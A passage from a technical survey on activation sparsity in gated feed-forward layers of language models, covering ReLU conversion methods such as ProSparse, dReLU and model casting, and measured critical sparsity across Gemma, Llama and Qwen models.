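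So a small model can learn to predict text about equally well whether or not a strong match produces a strong write, and training shapes its units around whichever gate it has. Evidence for the memory reading therefore has to come from what researchers find inside trained units, not from how well SwiGLU models predict text. MemGLU also removes the difference between an open and a closed side, since gate values of 0.88 and −0.88 have equally strong effects. Shazeer's bilinear layer has no closed side either, and it beat ReLU as well.

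Evidence from larger models suggests more narrowly that they can do without the most extreme coefficients. Large SwiGLU coefficients grow roughly as the square of the input, and the resulting extreme values can disrupt training, especially with low-precision numbers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions a SwiGLU with clamping, meaning fixed limits on its values. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers a family that includes trillion-parameter models, reports that performance did not suffer when the gate was limited to at most 10 and the up value to between −10 and 10. These limits keep every coefficient between about −100 and 100.

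*PowLU* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) went further, replacing SiLU for positive gate values with z raised to the power 3/(√z + 1), times σ(z). By that formula, the gate's output peaks at about 5.3, near a gate value of 13, then falls slowly toward 1. In models with 7.9 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens, PowLU scored higher than SwiGLU on 14 of 17 benchmarks, though mostly by small margins and with only one model of each kind. The paper also reports competitive results at 124 billion parameters. An unbounded gate thus appears unnecessary in large models too. But a ceiling of 5.3 still allows a good match to contribute far more than a poor one, and MemGLU's much lower ceiling has been tried only in models of up to 30 million parameters.

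## Converting gated models back to ReLU (2023 to 2026)

MemGLU and PowLU were gates for new models. Researchers have also changed the gates of existing models by replacing SiLU with ReLU and training further, mostly to make the models faster. Conversion matters for the memory reading because it gives exact zeros to models that began as ordinary SwiGLU models.

### The recipe

ReLU conversion, which many papers call "ReLUfication", starts with a trained model. The researcher replaces SiLU with ReLU in every feed-forward layer and keeps all the weights. Negative gate values now give exactly zero, and positive ones give slightly more than before. The difference between the two functions is

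ReLU(z) − SiLU(z) = |z| × σ(−|z|)

Replacing SiLU with ReLU changes a gate's output by at most about 0.28, and by the same amount for inputs z and −z. These small changes occur in thousands of units in every layer at once, so the model's loss jumps.

Switching a gated model to ReLU raises its loss, but further training on ordinary text brings it back down. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), Lomeli, Douze and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter gated model with SiLU and switched to ReLU for the last 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps. The loss spiked at the switch and then recovered quickly, with no optimizer reset or new warm-up period.

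Two optional steps produce more zeros. One is an L1 penalty, which adds λ Σᵢ|mᵢ| to the training loss, where λ sets its strength. Every nonzero coefficient then raises the loss, so training pushes the less useful ones toward zero. With ReLU, a coefficient is exactly zero whenever its gate value is negative, whereas SiLU has no range of gate values that gives exactly zero. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, found that an L1 penalty on a model that kept SiLU produced no significant sparsity and made the model worse.

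Training can halve a unit's penalty without setting any more of its activations to zero, by halving the unit's up vector and doubling its value vector. Weight decay, a common training term that shrinks large weights, limits this.

The other optional step raises the threshold from zero to a small positive number t. The function then outputs zero for every gate value below t, which removes weak matches as well as mismatches.

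### ReLU Strikes Back and ProSparse

Zhang and colleagues had already converted BERT, an ungated GELU model, to ReLU for their MoEfication work. In *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023), Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the activations of larger GELU and SiLU language models with ReLU during fine-tuning. They found much lower sparsity in gated layers than in ungated ones, according to Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues. They also tried a shifted ReLU, max(z − b, 0), to get more zeros, and reported sparsity of nearly 95%.

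In *ProSparse*, Song, Han and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce that figure. In their runs on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, neither plain nor shifted ReLU made the model sparser as training went on, and sparsity rose only during the stages with an L1 penalty.

ProSparse therefore uses all the steps above. After the swap, it applies a small constant penalty, then increases λ in stages along a smooth curve, and finally raises the threshold above zero. Song and colleagues converted two Llama 2 models and MiniCPM-1B, a small model for phones and similar devices. They compared the results with ReluLLaMA, an earlier conversion that used only the swap and further training. The scores are averages over seven groups of tests, including coding, reading comprehension and mathematics.

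| Model | Original score | ReluLLaMA zeros | ReluLLaMA score | ProSparse zeros | ProSparse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.96 | 66.98% | 37.62 | 89.32% | 38.46 |
| Llama 2 13B | 44.06 | 71.56% | 42.74 | 88.80% | 44.90 |
| MiniCPM-1B | 44.44 | – | – | 87.89% | 44.72 |

Each feed-forward layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units. On an average token, about 3,630 of them are active in ReluLLaMA and about 1,180 in the ProSparse version. Nearly all of this reduction came from the penalty, since raising the threshold only increased the share of zeros from 88.11% to 89.32%.

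The 7B conversion took 89 billion training tokens, or 4.5% of the 2 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 2. With only 35 billion tokens, ProSparse did worse than conversions without a penalty. The gradual schedule for λ also mattered. When λ was fixed at 0.1 from the start, a model trained on the same number of tokens reached 88.62% zeros, but its average score was 36.34.

The scores do not show that conversion preserves a model's performance, let alone improves it. Song and colleagues trained the converted models partly on instruction data, meaning examples of tasks with good answers, but compared them with the original Llama 2, which did not get that extra training. The new data may have raised some scores while conversion lowered others. In the 7B model, coding rose from 16.37 to 19.42, while commonsense reasoning fell from 69.59 to 66.27. A fair control would be the SiLU model after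 training on the same 89 billion tokens.

The 89% is also a choice, not a fact about how many units Llama 2 needs. For the 7B model, Song and colleagues fitted the relation

zeros (%) ≈ 100 − exp(3.49 − 1.76 × λ^0.30)

where λ is the penalty in the last stage. It gives 79% zeros for λ = 0.01 and 86% for λ = 0.1. They fitted it mainly to describe strong penalties, but at λ = 0 it gives 67%, almost exactly ReluLLaMA's figure.

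### One ReLU or two

These conversions apply ReLU only to the gate value, which produces Shazeer's ReGLU layer. Its nonzero coefficients can still be negative because the up value keeps its sign.

*Turbo Sparse*, a 2024 paper by Song, Xie and colleagues (a different Song), added a second ReLU. Its function, dReLU, gives the coefficient

mᵢ = ReLU(gᵢ · x) × ReLU(uᵢ · x)

Take one unit and four tokens, with a gate value of 2 or −1 and an up value of 3 or −3.

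| Gate value | Up value | SwiGLU | ReLU on the gate | dReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | −6 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the unit's value vector raises the score of "Paris". On the second token, the original unit lowers that score. With ReLU on the gate, the unit lowers it slightly more, and with dReLU it leaves the score unchanged.

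ReLU on the gate removes the two smallest coefficients in the table. dReLU also removes one of the two largest, so it changes the model much more. By construction, dReLU restores two of the four assumptions, that silent units contribute nothing and that no unit subtracts. A dReLU unit fires only if the input matches both its gate vector and its up vector, and its strength depends on both, so dReLU does not restore the idea that one key decides the match.

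dReLU also ends the freedom to choose a unit's sign. In a SwiGLU model, flipping the signs of a unit's up and value vectors changes nothing. After the flip, however, dReLU would keep the second token's contribution and delete the first token's. The half of a unit that dReLU deletes therefore depends on an arbitrary feature of the original model. A researcher could choose the better sign for each unit before converting, but if both sides of a unit are useful, either choice loses something that further training has to replace.

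Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Bug or Feature²* that Turbo Sparse reached about 90% sparsity on Mistral-7B, a SwiGLU model. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* that continued pretraining recovered most of the original model's benchmark performance. They also note that the high sparsity figure applies only to the numbers that multiply the value vectors, so a much larger share of the whole model remains active than this figure suggests.

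That 90% is not directly comparable to ProSparse's 89%, because dReLU applies two ReLUs and ProSparse applies one. If up values are positive half the time regardless of the gate, a layer with 30% of its gates open has 70% zeros with one ReLU and 85% with two. On that assumption, 90% sparsity under dReLU means about 20% of the gates are open, compared with 11% in the ProSparse model. Training may break the assumption, but part of dReLU's sparsity comes from removing negative coefficients, not from gates that respond to fewer inputs.

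An activation function can produce exact zeros and still keep negative values. Richter and colleagues use a two-sided threshold in their model, which is not a standard transformer. The threshold sets every value between −Δ and Δ to zero and moves the rest toward zero by Δ. With Δ = 1, the values 3, 0.4 and −3 become 2, 0 and −2. The researchers kept both signs because earlier work had found that large activations of either sign are important.

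### Why the swap costs so little

Shvetsov and colleagues argue that converting a model to ReLU changes it little because training has already pushed most inputs of the activation function below zero. GELU and SiLU turn many of those inputs into small outputs, which ReLU replaces with zero.

Shvetsov and colleagues build their explanation on Li and colleagues' argument about early training, in which an untrained unit adds noise and training lowers its activation. Li and colleagues proved this for the end of a network. Shvetsov and colleagues extended the proof to ReLU layers at any depth and weakened one of its conditions, allowing the effects of different units on the output to be positively correlated.

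Shvetsov and colleagues then trace the effect to the weights. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the product of the gradient at the unit's dot product and the input entry that the weight multiplies. Early in training, this gradient is positive on average. If the input comes directly from a ReLU, its entries are never negative. The weight therefore tends to fall, which makes later dot products more negative. They call this negative weight drift. In a simple network of stacked layers, it appeared with ReLU, GELU and SiLU, even on random data.

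Three GELU models were converted to ReLU with one pass through the training data. The first percentage column shows the percentage of inputs to the activation function that were negative before and after conversion.

| Model | Negative inputs | Zeros after conversion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network (MLP) | 63.2% → 70.4% | 70.4% | 51.49% → 51.55% |
| ResNet | 58.3% → 57.7% | 57.8% | 94.03% → 93.05% |
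| MaxViT-Tiny | 70.5% → 74.0% | 74.0% | 70.30% → 70.15% |

All three models classify images, and Shvetsov and colleagues describe none of them as having gated feed-forward layers. Their only language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-nano, has no gates, and they did not convert it. When it used GELU, 89.3% of the activation function's inputs were negative.

The explanation therefore needs two further steps before it applies to Llama. Shvetsov and colleagues note that in a transformer, the weights that receive inputs directly from an activation function are the ones after it. A gate vector instead multiplies the residual stream, whose entries can be positive or negative, so weight drift does not directly explain why gate values would become negative.

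In an ungated GELU layer, a negative input gives an output between about −0.17 and 0, so setting it to zero can't change much. In a SwiGLU layer, a large up value can turn SiLU's small negative output into a large coefficient, which ReLU would set to zero. How much conversion disrupts the model therefore depends on how often negative gate inputs coincide with large up values.

The results from gated models fit the main claim. After simply replacing the activation function with ReLU and retraining, 67% of activations were zero in ReluLLaMA-7B and 80% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model of Lomeli, Douze and colleagues. Although these figures were measured after retraining, it would be surprising if most gate values had been positive before retraining.

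### Preparing for the switch

Lomeli, Douze and colleagues used stochastic activations to prepare models that were known in advance to end up with ReLU. For most of training, negative gate values go through SiLU with probability p and through ReLU otherwise. The model therefore learns to work with the zeros that ReLU produces, while SiLU keeps its units trainable. ReLU passes no gradient back from a negative input, so with ReLU alone, a unit whose gate value is negative on every token would stop learning. The last 5% of the steps use only ReLU.

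The gated models had 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters and were trained on 47 and 80 billion tokens. The table gives the loss on held-out text, with p = 0.3 for the random mixture.

| Training | Zeros (1.5B model) | Loss, 1.5B | Loss, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU throughout | 0.0002% | 2.122 | 1.974 |
| ReLU throughout | 94.8% | 2.161 | 2.043 |
| Random mixture, then ReLU | 88.5% | 2.138 | 1.992 |

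In the 3B model, the method closed about three-quarters of the gap between ReLU and SiLU. The average score on 12 benchmark measures was 0.515 with SiLU, 0.486 with ReLU throughout and 0.509 with the mixture. A model trained with SiLU until the final switch had 79.9% zeros but did not outperform the model that used ReLU from the start.

Even after this preparation, the model needed the final stage. A 1.5B model trained on the mixture to the end had a loss of 2.305 when run with ReLU. Using the last 5% of training, about 2.4 billion tokens, for the final stage lowered the loss to 2.138.

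The 94.8% for the model trained with ReLU throughout is partly misleading. A large fraction of this model's gate vectors had shrunk to less than a thousandth of the average length, and Lomeli and colleagues call the corresponding units dead neurons. A dead unit adds a zero to the count on every token without being selective. Li and colleagues had found no dead units in the first layer of T5. The model trained mostly with SiLU also had none, so its lower figure of 88.5% is better evidence of selectivity.

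### ReLU gates from the start

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained gated models with ReLU and an L1 penalty from the start instead of converting existing models. The four models had 0.5 to 2 billion parameters and were trained on 10 to 40 billion tokens.

Even without a penalty, the 1.5B model trained by Cetin and colleagues used an average of 911 of the 5,632 units in a layer, so 84% of the activations were zero. A mild penalty reduced the number of active units much further. At the strength they recommend, the average token activated 39 units per layer in the smallest model and 24 in the largest. Average accuracy on seven reasoning tasks was 40.4% both with and without sparsity at 0.5B. At 2B, it was 48.8% with sparsity and 49.1% without.

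These are by far the lowest counts for any gated model in this section, low enough for a person to read through the active units one at a time. In the 1.5B model, though, the token with the highest count in a layer often activated more than ten times as many units as the average token. Fragments of web addresses such as "doi" and "nih", and the beginnings of contractions such as "couldn", activated the fewest units, while words like "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" were among those that activated the most. The first tokens of a text also activated many more units than later ones.

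Cetin and colleagues call the increase in loss negligible because the loss stayed within 2% of that of the model without a penalty. A 2% increase would not be small in this field, since SwiGLU's whole advantage over ungated ReLU in Shazeer's tests was 2.4% of the loss. Their preliminary results also suggest that measures against dead neurons can improve very sparse models, so some of the inactive units here may also be unused capacity.

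Ungated models can reach high sparsity without a penalty or a conversion. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B, which uses squared ReLU and no gates in its feed-forward layers. On average, 92.73% of its coefficients were zero. This average varied little between batches of text, and the lowest of 256 batches was 91.76%. The nonzero coefficients can't be negative and each unit has a single key, so the model meets the memory reading's assumptions about zero and negative coefficients, and about keys, without modification. However, squaring makes its large coefficients grow faster than those of a plain ReLU unit.

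### Model casting

Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues ran the most controlled test of conversion so far, using a method they call model casting. Instead of ReLU, it uses a function called R-S+, which is zero for negative gate values and identical to SiLU for positive ones. By the formula for the difference between ReLU and SiLU, this avoids half of the disturbance that switching to ReLU would cause, because the function's output for positive gate values doesn't change.

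Model casting also lets the researcher choose the sparsity. After each training step, the program compares the share of zeros with a target, then multiplies the L1 penalty by 1.03 if there are too few zeros or divides it by 1.03 if there are too many. The penalty applies only to the gate's output, whereas ProSparse penalizes the full coefficient.

This experiment has a proper control, unlike ProSparse. All versions started from the same SiLU model with 0.81 billion parameters, and the comparison model received the same additional training but kept SiLU.

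| Additional training with | Zeros | Loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | none | 2.145 | – |
| ReLU | 76% | 2.159 | +0.65% |
| R-S+ | 69% | 2.153 | +0.36% |
| R-S+ and L1 penalty | 89% | 2.160 | +0.68% |

Conversion therefore does make models worse, but only slightly. With the penalty, R-S+ gave many more zeros than ReLU for about the same loss. The 90% target lowered performance on 12 downstream tasks by 0.4 percentage points. The relative increase in loss was smaller in models with 5.8 billion parameters and larger in a mixture-of-experts model, where the loss rose by 0.083, or about 4%, at 88.6% zeros.

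The converted models need less arithmetic because a closed gate makes the unit's up value irrelevant. A computer can calculate all the gate values first, then skip the up vector and the value vector of every closed unit. If a share s of the gate values are zero, the layer needs (3 − 2s)/3 of its original arithmetic, or 40% when s = 0.9. This fraction can't fall below a third, because every gate value must still be computed. To get around this limit, Lomeli and colleagues also designed a gate with far fewer parameters, which works best in models that have it from the start.

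They also converted Qwen3-1.7B, a finished model from Alibaba, with less favorable results. Its loss on their held-out text was 1.843 before conversion. With a target of 90% zeros, the loss was 1.912 after training on 20 tokens per parameter and 1.875 after 100 tokens per parameter (roughly 170 billion tokens), still 1.7% above the original. The converted model also scored 1.6 points lower on the downstream tasks than a control with the same additional training.

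### From the converted model to the original

Suppose someone finds that a unit in a converted Llama model responds to French place names. The finding is more useful if it also holds for the same unit in the original SwiGLU model, which is the one people use.

Shvetsov and colleagues give a reason to expect that it would. They did not measure the change in the weights, but infer that conversion barely changes them because the total share of negative inputs is nearly the same before and after. That share would also stay the same if a unit's gate closed on a thousand texts and opened on a thousand others, even though the unit would then be active on different texts. In their simple network, the share rose by 7 percentage points, so at least 7% of inputs changed sign. None of their models had gated feed-forward layers.

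The amount of retraining is a reason to doubt that the units kept their roles, since it gave them plenty of opportunity to change, though it does not prove that they did. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues trained their models on 80 tokens per parameter before casting them. The models then needed up to 25 more tokens per parameter to return to their loss from just before casting without a penalty, and between 30 and 55 with one. The upper end is more than two-thirds of the original training. Part of the retraining went into restarting, because the researchers reset the optimizer and warmed up the learning rate again.

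The experiments in *Stochastic activations* suggest a trade-off between staying close to the original model and keeping its quality. When the model switched from SiLU to ReLU for the last 5% of the steps, the learning rate had already fallen to a sixtieth of its peak, so the weights could change little. The converted model probably stayed close to the original and still produced 80% zeros, but Lomeli, Douze and colleagues judged it uncompetitive. The conversions that kept their quality either trained for much longer or prepared the model from the beginning. Models prepared from the beginning have no ordinary SwiGLU original for comparison.

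An L1 penalty weakens the connection further. ReluLLaMA-7B had about 3,630 active units per layer on an average token, and ProSparse cut that to 1,180. Two-thirds of the coefficients that remained active after a plain swap to ReLU were therefore inactive in the sparser model. They may have contributed almost nothing in the original model, or training may have moved their function to other units, which would then respond to new patterns. The two models' similar benchmark scores are consistent with either explanation.

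Loss, benchmark scores and counts of zeros can't distinguish between these possibilities. A direct test would measure the angle between a unit's gate vectors before and after conversion, and compare the texts on which the unit fires most strongly. R-S+ without a penalty would be the natural place to start, because it leaves open gates untouched and raises loss the least. A dReLU model would be a poor choice, because its units have lost one of their two signs and any patterns associated with that sign.

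## Measured sparsity in gated models (2024 to 2025)

Converted models are sparse partly because researchers trained them to be, so they can't show how sparse an ordinary gated model is. Ordinary gated models have hardly any activations that are exactly zero. Estimates of their approximate sparsity range from under 50% to over 70%, depending on how researchers rank the units and how much damage to the model they accept from dropping the lowest-ranked ones.

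### Ranking units by what they write

The simplest way to rank units is by the output of the activation function, SiLU(gate value). In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang and colleagues rejected this ranking because a unit with an up value of zero contributes nothing, however large its gate output. They instead used the length of a unit's whole contribution, |mᵢ|‖vᵢ‖, which depends on the gate value, the up value and the value vector.

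They still needed a threshold. Contributions get longer toward the top of the model, so a single cutoff would silence the lower layers first. Zhang and colleagues therefore fixed the error instead. If D is the set of dropped units, the cumulative error of tail truncation (CETT) is

CETT = ‖Σᵢ∈D mᵢvᵢ‖ / ‖FFN(x)‖

Suppose three units output the vectors (6, 0), (0.6, 0) and (−0.3, 0.3), and the threshold is a length of 1. The last two vectors fall below it. Their sum is (0.3, 0.3), with a length of 0.42, and the whole layer's output is (6.3, 0.3), with a length of 6.31. The CETT is the ratio of these two lengths, about 0.07. Given a maximum average CETT, the procedure tests about a thousand candidate thresholds drawn from the measured lengths and keeps the highest one that stays within the limit.

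Zhang and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 7B on about 131,000 tokens of text. In every layer, most units produced short output vectors and a few produced long ones. The distributions of lengths looked similar across layers once they divided each by its layer's maximum. Dropping the 70% of units with the smallest contributions gave a CETT of 0.2, meaning that the outputs of those 7,700 units, out of 11,008 in a layer, added up to a vector a fifth as long as the layer's output. In this model, then, the thousands of small contributions together mostly mattered less than the few large ones, which the SwiGLU formula does not guarantee.

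The model's average score on six benchmarks fell by about 1% when Zhang and colleagues removed 70% of units, and by over 5% when they removed 95%. So roughly 3,300 units per layer were enough for nearly full performance. ReluLLaMA-7B, the plain ReLU conversion of the same model, has a similar number of active units (3,630), but they may not be the same units. ReLU removes units whose gate values are negative, while Zhang and colleagues removed units whose contributions were small.

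### Four activation functions

The same paper compares models trained from scratch with different activation functions. Each had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The ungated models had wider layers to compensate for the missing up vectors.

| Activation | Units per layer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 5,376 | 50.53% |
| ReLU² (ungated) | 8,192 | 50.48% |
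| ReGLU | 5,376 | 50.36% |
| ReLU (ungated) | 8,192 | 48.85% |

SwiGLU was the least sparse of the four models, with a higher CETT than the ReLU variants for any given share of dropped units. ReLU² (squared ReLU) was usually the sparsest. With 95% of its units dropped, its CETT was 0.2, a little over half that of ReLU and ReGLU. In all four models, accuracy held roughly steady up to a CETT of 0.2 and then fell quickly, so Zhang and colleagues recommend 0.2 as a working limit.

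Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported less favorable early results in *Dynamic Activation Pitfalls in LLaMA Models*. They found that LLaMA models usually did worse than ReLU models under methods that skip units, especially at high sparsity. They attributed this partly to the activation function and partly to the difficulty of predicting which units to skip. Zhang and colleagues avoided the prediction problem by computing every unit before deciding which to drop, so their 70% is what a perfect predictor could achieve.

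### More training makes SiLU models denser

A CETT limit of 0.2 is somewhat arbitrary because CETT measures the error inside a layer, not the harm to the model. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) instead used binary search to find the CETT limit at which perplexity on held-out text is exactly 1% worse than with all units running. They defined the model's sparsity as the share of units below the threshold at that limit. At this 1% tolerance, average scores on commonsense and reading tests barely changed.

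This measure also changes the figure for ReLU models. In one with 0.8 billion parameters, it gave a count of active units 61% lower than the count of nonzero values.

Luo and colleagues trained gated models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, one set with SiLU and one with ReLU, and measured their sparsity throughout training. The two sets moved in opposite directions. They fitted the share of active units, A, to the number of training tokens in billions, D:

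SiLU: A = A₀ − c/D^α

ReLU: A = A₀ + exp(b − cD^α)

A₀ is the share that each curve approaches with unlimited data. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, the fitted curves give the following values.

| Training tokens | SiLU, active units | ReLU, active units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 32.4% | 9.8% |
| 100 billion | 37.6% | 9.2% |
| Unlimited (A₀) | 38.2% | 7.8% |

Across all five sizes, the limits were 38% to 41% for SiLU and 6% to 8% for ReLU. The SiLU and ReLU models had comparable training losses and benchmark scores, though the SiLU models used about five times as many units.

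The measure itself can't fully explain why SiLU models become less sparse with training, because ReLU models became sparser as they improved under the same test. It could explain part of the change, since a better-trained model makes finer predictions, and removing small contributions could harm them more. Luo and colleagues interpret growing sparsity as a sign that units are specializing, but that would mean SiLU models become less specialized as they learn, which seems unlikely. It is more plausible that SiLU models learn to use small values, which a ReLU gate can't produce on its closed side, though nobody has tested this directly.

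### The top-p rule

Szatkowski and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on finished models from three families. They wanted a rule that needed no calibration and would work on any vector inside the layer, including vectors that are not lists of units. Their top-p rule keeps the largest entries of a vector v until these account for a fraction p of its total size:

top-p(v) = s ⊙ v

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and s is the list of zeros and ones with the fewest ones that satisfies

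Σᵢ sᵢ|vᵢ| ≥ p × Σᵢ|vᵢ|

The absolute values of v = (4, −3, 1.5, −1, 0.5) sum to 10, so with p = 0.8, those of the kept entries must sum to at least 8. The two largest sum to 7 and the three largest sum to 8.5, so three entries are kept. The result is (4, −3, 1.5, 0, 0), which has a sparsity of 40%. With p = 0.7, two entries are enough and sparsity is 60%, while p = 0.9 requires four entries and gives a sparsity of 20%.

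The sparsity depends on the vector as well as on p. For (8, −1, 0.5, −0.3, 0.2), whose absolute values also sum to 10, p = 0.8 keeps one entry and gives 80% sparsity. For (2, −2, 2, −2, 2), it keeps four and gives 20%. The rule uses only absolute values, so it keeps large negative coefficients as well as large positive ones.

Szatkowski and colleagues also tried two alternatives to top-p. Top-k, which keeps a fixed number of entries, gave nearly the same results. Max-p, which keeps every entry above a fixed fraction of the largest one, did worse in some settings. They preferred top-p because one set of p values worked across model sizes, while k would have to be chosen again for each size.

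Top-p ignores the length of the value vector, unlike the ranking in *ReLU² Wins*. This is a weakness because a coefficient can be made larger and its value vector shorter without changing their product. A rule that included the value vector might find more sparsity, and Szatkowski and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound.

### Critical sparsity in thirteen models

Szatkowski and colleagues define a model's critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original performance, so a model that starts at 70% accuracy can fall no lower than 69.3%. To find it, they applied top-p in every layer with a range of p values, recorded the average sparsity each produced, and measured accuracy on nine tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

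They did this separately for four vectors: the input x, the gate outputs (after the activation function), the up values and the coefficients. Zeroing a unit's gate output or up value also zeroes its coefficient, so zeroing entries in any of the last three vectors removes whole units, and the three methods differ only in how they select those units. Zeroing entries in the input removes dimensions of the layer's input, so every unit still runs but computes from an incomplete input. The table gives critical sparsity for the pretrained models, in percent.

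| Model | Input | Gate output | Up value | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.5 | 22.8 | 33.0 | 50.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.6 | 28.5 | 39.7 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.0 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.8 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.1 | 26.5 | 28.8 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.9 | 25.5 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 42.0 | 17.2 | 29.2 | 46.5 |
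| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 40.1 | 25.9 | 35.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 39.4 | 39.6 | 43.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.9 | 37.3 | 43.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 47.4 | 48.0 | 52.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 54.1 | 40.2 | 52.5 | 65.7 |

The coefficients are sparsest in all thirteen models, usually by a wide margin. The gate outputs are sparser than the layer's input in only three models, by at most 2.2 points. This is surprising because SiLU squeezes negative values toward zero, and the input has not passed through a similar function.

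Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that the gate may overtake the input in models above about 30 billion parameters, but the evidence is thin. It comes mainly from Gemma 3 27B. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the largest model they tested, the gate is 14 points behind. Gemma also uses GELU in its gates instead of SiLU, so the gate's lead in the 27B model could come from the activation function, the training or the size.

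The 52% for Llama 3.1 8B is well below the 70% that Zhang and colleagues found for Llama 2 7B at a similar loss of performance. The two measurements used different ranking rules and tests. Llama 3.1 also trained on far more text, which would make it denser according to the trend in *Sparsing Law*. Nobody has separated these causes, but the gap is a fair indication of how much reported sparsity can vary with the method.

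### Why the product is sparser than the gate

A percentage of zeroed entries means little without a baseline, because any vector has some entries that are smaller than others. *Prox* supplies a useful one. In Qwen3-8B, the layer's input followed roughly a Gaussian distribution, the ordinary bell curve, while the coefficients were closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails. (Histograms published with CATS and TEAL, two methods for skipping small values, also peak at zero.)

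The formulas in *Prox* give the share of a vector's sum of squares that disappears with its smallest entries.

| Smallest entries removed | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 70% | 21.7% | 12.1% |

Removing the smallest 40% of values by magnitude has little effect even when the values are normally distributed. A critical sparsity of 28% or 40% is therefore no evidence that a gate acts as a switch that is off for most inputs. The 60% to 74% found for the coefficients of larger models is harder to explain with a normal distribution, but those coefficients could still follow a smooth distribution such as the Laplace, which has no gap between active and inactive units.

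Multiplication helps explain the difference, because a product tends to be small when either factor is small. If 40% of gate outputs and 40% of up values are small, independently of one another, then 64% of units have at least one small factor. Ranking units by gate output alone identifies only some of these, and can put units in the wrong order. For example, a unit with a gate output of 0.2 and an up value of 5 has a coefficient of 1, but it ranks below a unit with a gate output of 1 and an up value of 0.1, whose coefficient is 0.1.

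Other experiments gave similar results. In mixture-of-experts models, *FloE* (2025) reports that zeroing small coefficients did the least damage, zeroing small up values slightly more, and zeroing small gate outputs the most. Zeroing 80% of units by up value was about as harmful as zeroing 90% by coefficient. Yin and Li (2026), in *SGA-Sparse*, found that the up value was a much better guide than the gate to which units to zero in Llama 3 models at 50% sparsity and above. In Llama 3.2 3B at 85% sparsity, accuracy was 9.8 percentage points higher with the up value than with the gate.

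Yin and Li then trained the same model while running only the units with the largest gate outputs. At 75% sparsity, selecting units by gate output was initially 12.9 points worse than selecting them by up value, but training closed the gap. At 85%, selecting by gate output became better after about 2.5 billion tokens and was 1.5 points ahead after 10 billion. The gate in SwiGLU can therefore learn to identify the important units. Ordinary training does not push it to do this, because every unit runs and a large up value can compensate for a weak gate output.

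### Larger models

Critical sparsity of the coefficients rises steadily with size in Gemma and Llama. In Qwen it rises unevenly, and the 3B model is sparser than both the 7B and the 32B. Szatkowski and colleagues point to Qwen's uneven proportions of depth and width. Luo and colleagues had found that among small ReLU models of equal size, deeper and narrower ones were sparser up to a point. That pattern doesn't explain the order of the Qwen models either, because the 32B is narrower relative to its depth than the 14B but less sparse. Some of the unevenness may be noise, because where accuracy declines slowly, a small error in measuring it shifts the 99% point considerably.

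Two other studies found that size had little effect on sparsity in SiLU models. Luo and colleagues found that the limiting share of active units fell by only 2.7 percentage points as models grew from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that CETT rose with sparsity in much the same way in Llama 2 models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The results may be compatible, because CETT measures the error inside a layer, whereas critical sparsity also depends on how well the rest of the model tolerates that error. When Szatkowski and colleagues cut the input and the coefficients together, larger models kept their accuracy at lower values of p, meaning that they could lose a larger fraction of the total size of these vectors. The trend with size may therefore reflect robustness as much as the distribution of coefficients. A large model could have units that are no more selective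 than a small model's and still perform better than the small model when most of them are removed.

Sparsity percentages also don't show how many units remain active. At its critical sparsity, Gemma 3 1B keeps about 3,440 of 6,912 units per layer, and Gemma 3 27B keeps about 5,570 of 21,504. The larger model is sparser but has more active units to explain, as was the case with wide T5 models.

### The same model on different tasks

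The figures in the table are averages over nine tests, and Szatkowski and colleagues found large differences between tests. Models tended to tolerate more zeroing on tasks they were good at, but not reliably. The clearest published numbers are for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in many positions at once over repeated passes. Its critical sparsity for coefficients was 83% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and 51% on WinoGrande, a test of identifying what an ambiguous word refers to.

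Part of this spread probably comes from the 99% rule. On a test with 1,000 questions and a starting accuracy of 70%, a model falls below the threshold after losing eight correct answers, so chance can affect the result. But different measures of harm can disagree by far more than chance would explain. When *Prox* skipped 40% of the feed-forward computation in Gemma 3 12B, average accuracy on six tests fell only from 77.9 to 77.6, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.4 to 36.0, far beyond the 1% increase allowed in *Sparsing Law*. In most of the other models tested, keeping only the 30% of units with the largest coefficients raised perplexity by less than 3%.

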